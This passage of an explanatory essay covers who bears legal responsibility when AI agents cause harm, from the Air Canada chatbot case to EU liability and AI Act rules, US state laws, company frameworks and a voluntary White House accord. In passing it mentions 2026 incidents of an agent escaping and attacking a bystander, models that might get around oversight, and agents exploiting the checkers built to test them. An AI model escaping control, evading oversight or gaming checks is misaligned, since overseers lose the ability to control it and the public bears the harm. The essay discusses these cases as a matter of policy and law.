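An agent isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. A company that lets an agent deal with the public should therefore expect to be held responsible for what the agent tells people.

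Responsibility is less clear when an agent does something nobody asked for. Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The incidents of 2026 make one part of such a claim easier to prove, because a developer can no longer say that an escape was unforeseeable. Criminal hacking laws are harder to apply, since they usually require a person to have intended the unauthorised access. A customer's contract may also limit what it can recover from the developer, but a bystander such as Hugging Face never agreed to any such limit.

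In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. An injured person has to show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence, and courts can presume some of these when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so it wouldn't help the retailer.

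Liability changes how carefully firms supervise agents. In the earlier delegation example, each undetected failure cost the firm $2,000, and checking the agent's work was worthwhile until the agent succeeded about 96.5% of the time. If customers bore three-quarters of that loss, the firm would pay only $500 per failure and would save money by dropping the check once the agent reached about 84%. At that point, roughly one job in six would go wrong, compared with one in 29 at the original threshold.

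Safety laws apply before anyone is harmed. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, protect them from theft, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Once its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring take effect, the Act will also require that people can oversee, override and stop the systems involved. But it largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which is when the July attack happened.

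American rules are more limited. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to publish test results, safety frameworks and assessments of their frontier models. Anthropic would also require regular reports on overall risk and at least one independent evaluator. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, covers released models and, in some cases, internal models that might get around oversight.

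The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September, is voluntary, so a company that broke its promises would face no legal penalty under it. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It has had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as a reason for its agreements with outside evaluators. Amodei welcomes the accord but wants binding federal rules that set a minimum and let states go further.

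InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he would also leave existing liability in place, so a company would still have to answer for harm even if it had followed every new safety rule. Regulators, like the designers of checkers, can't foresee every exploit an agent might find. If following the rules protected a developer from lawsuits, the developer would have little reason to look for dangers the rules didn't cover.
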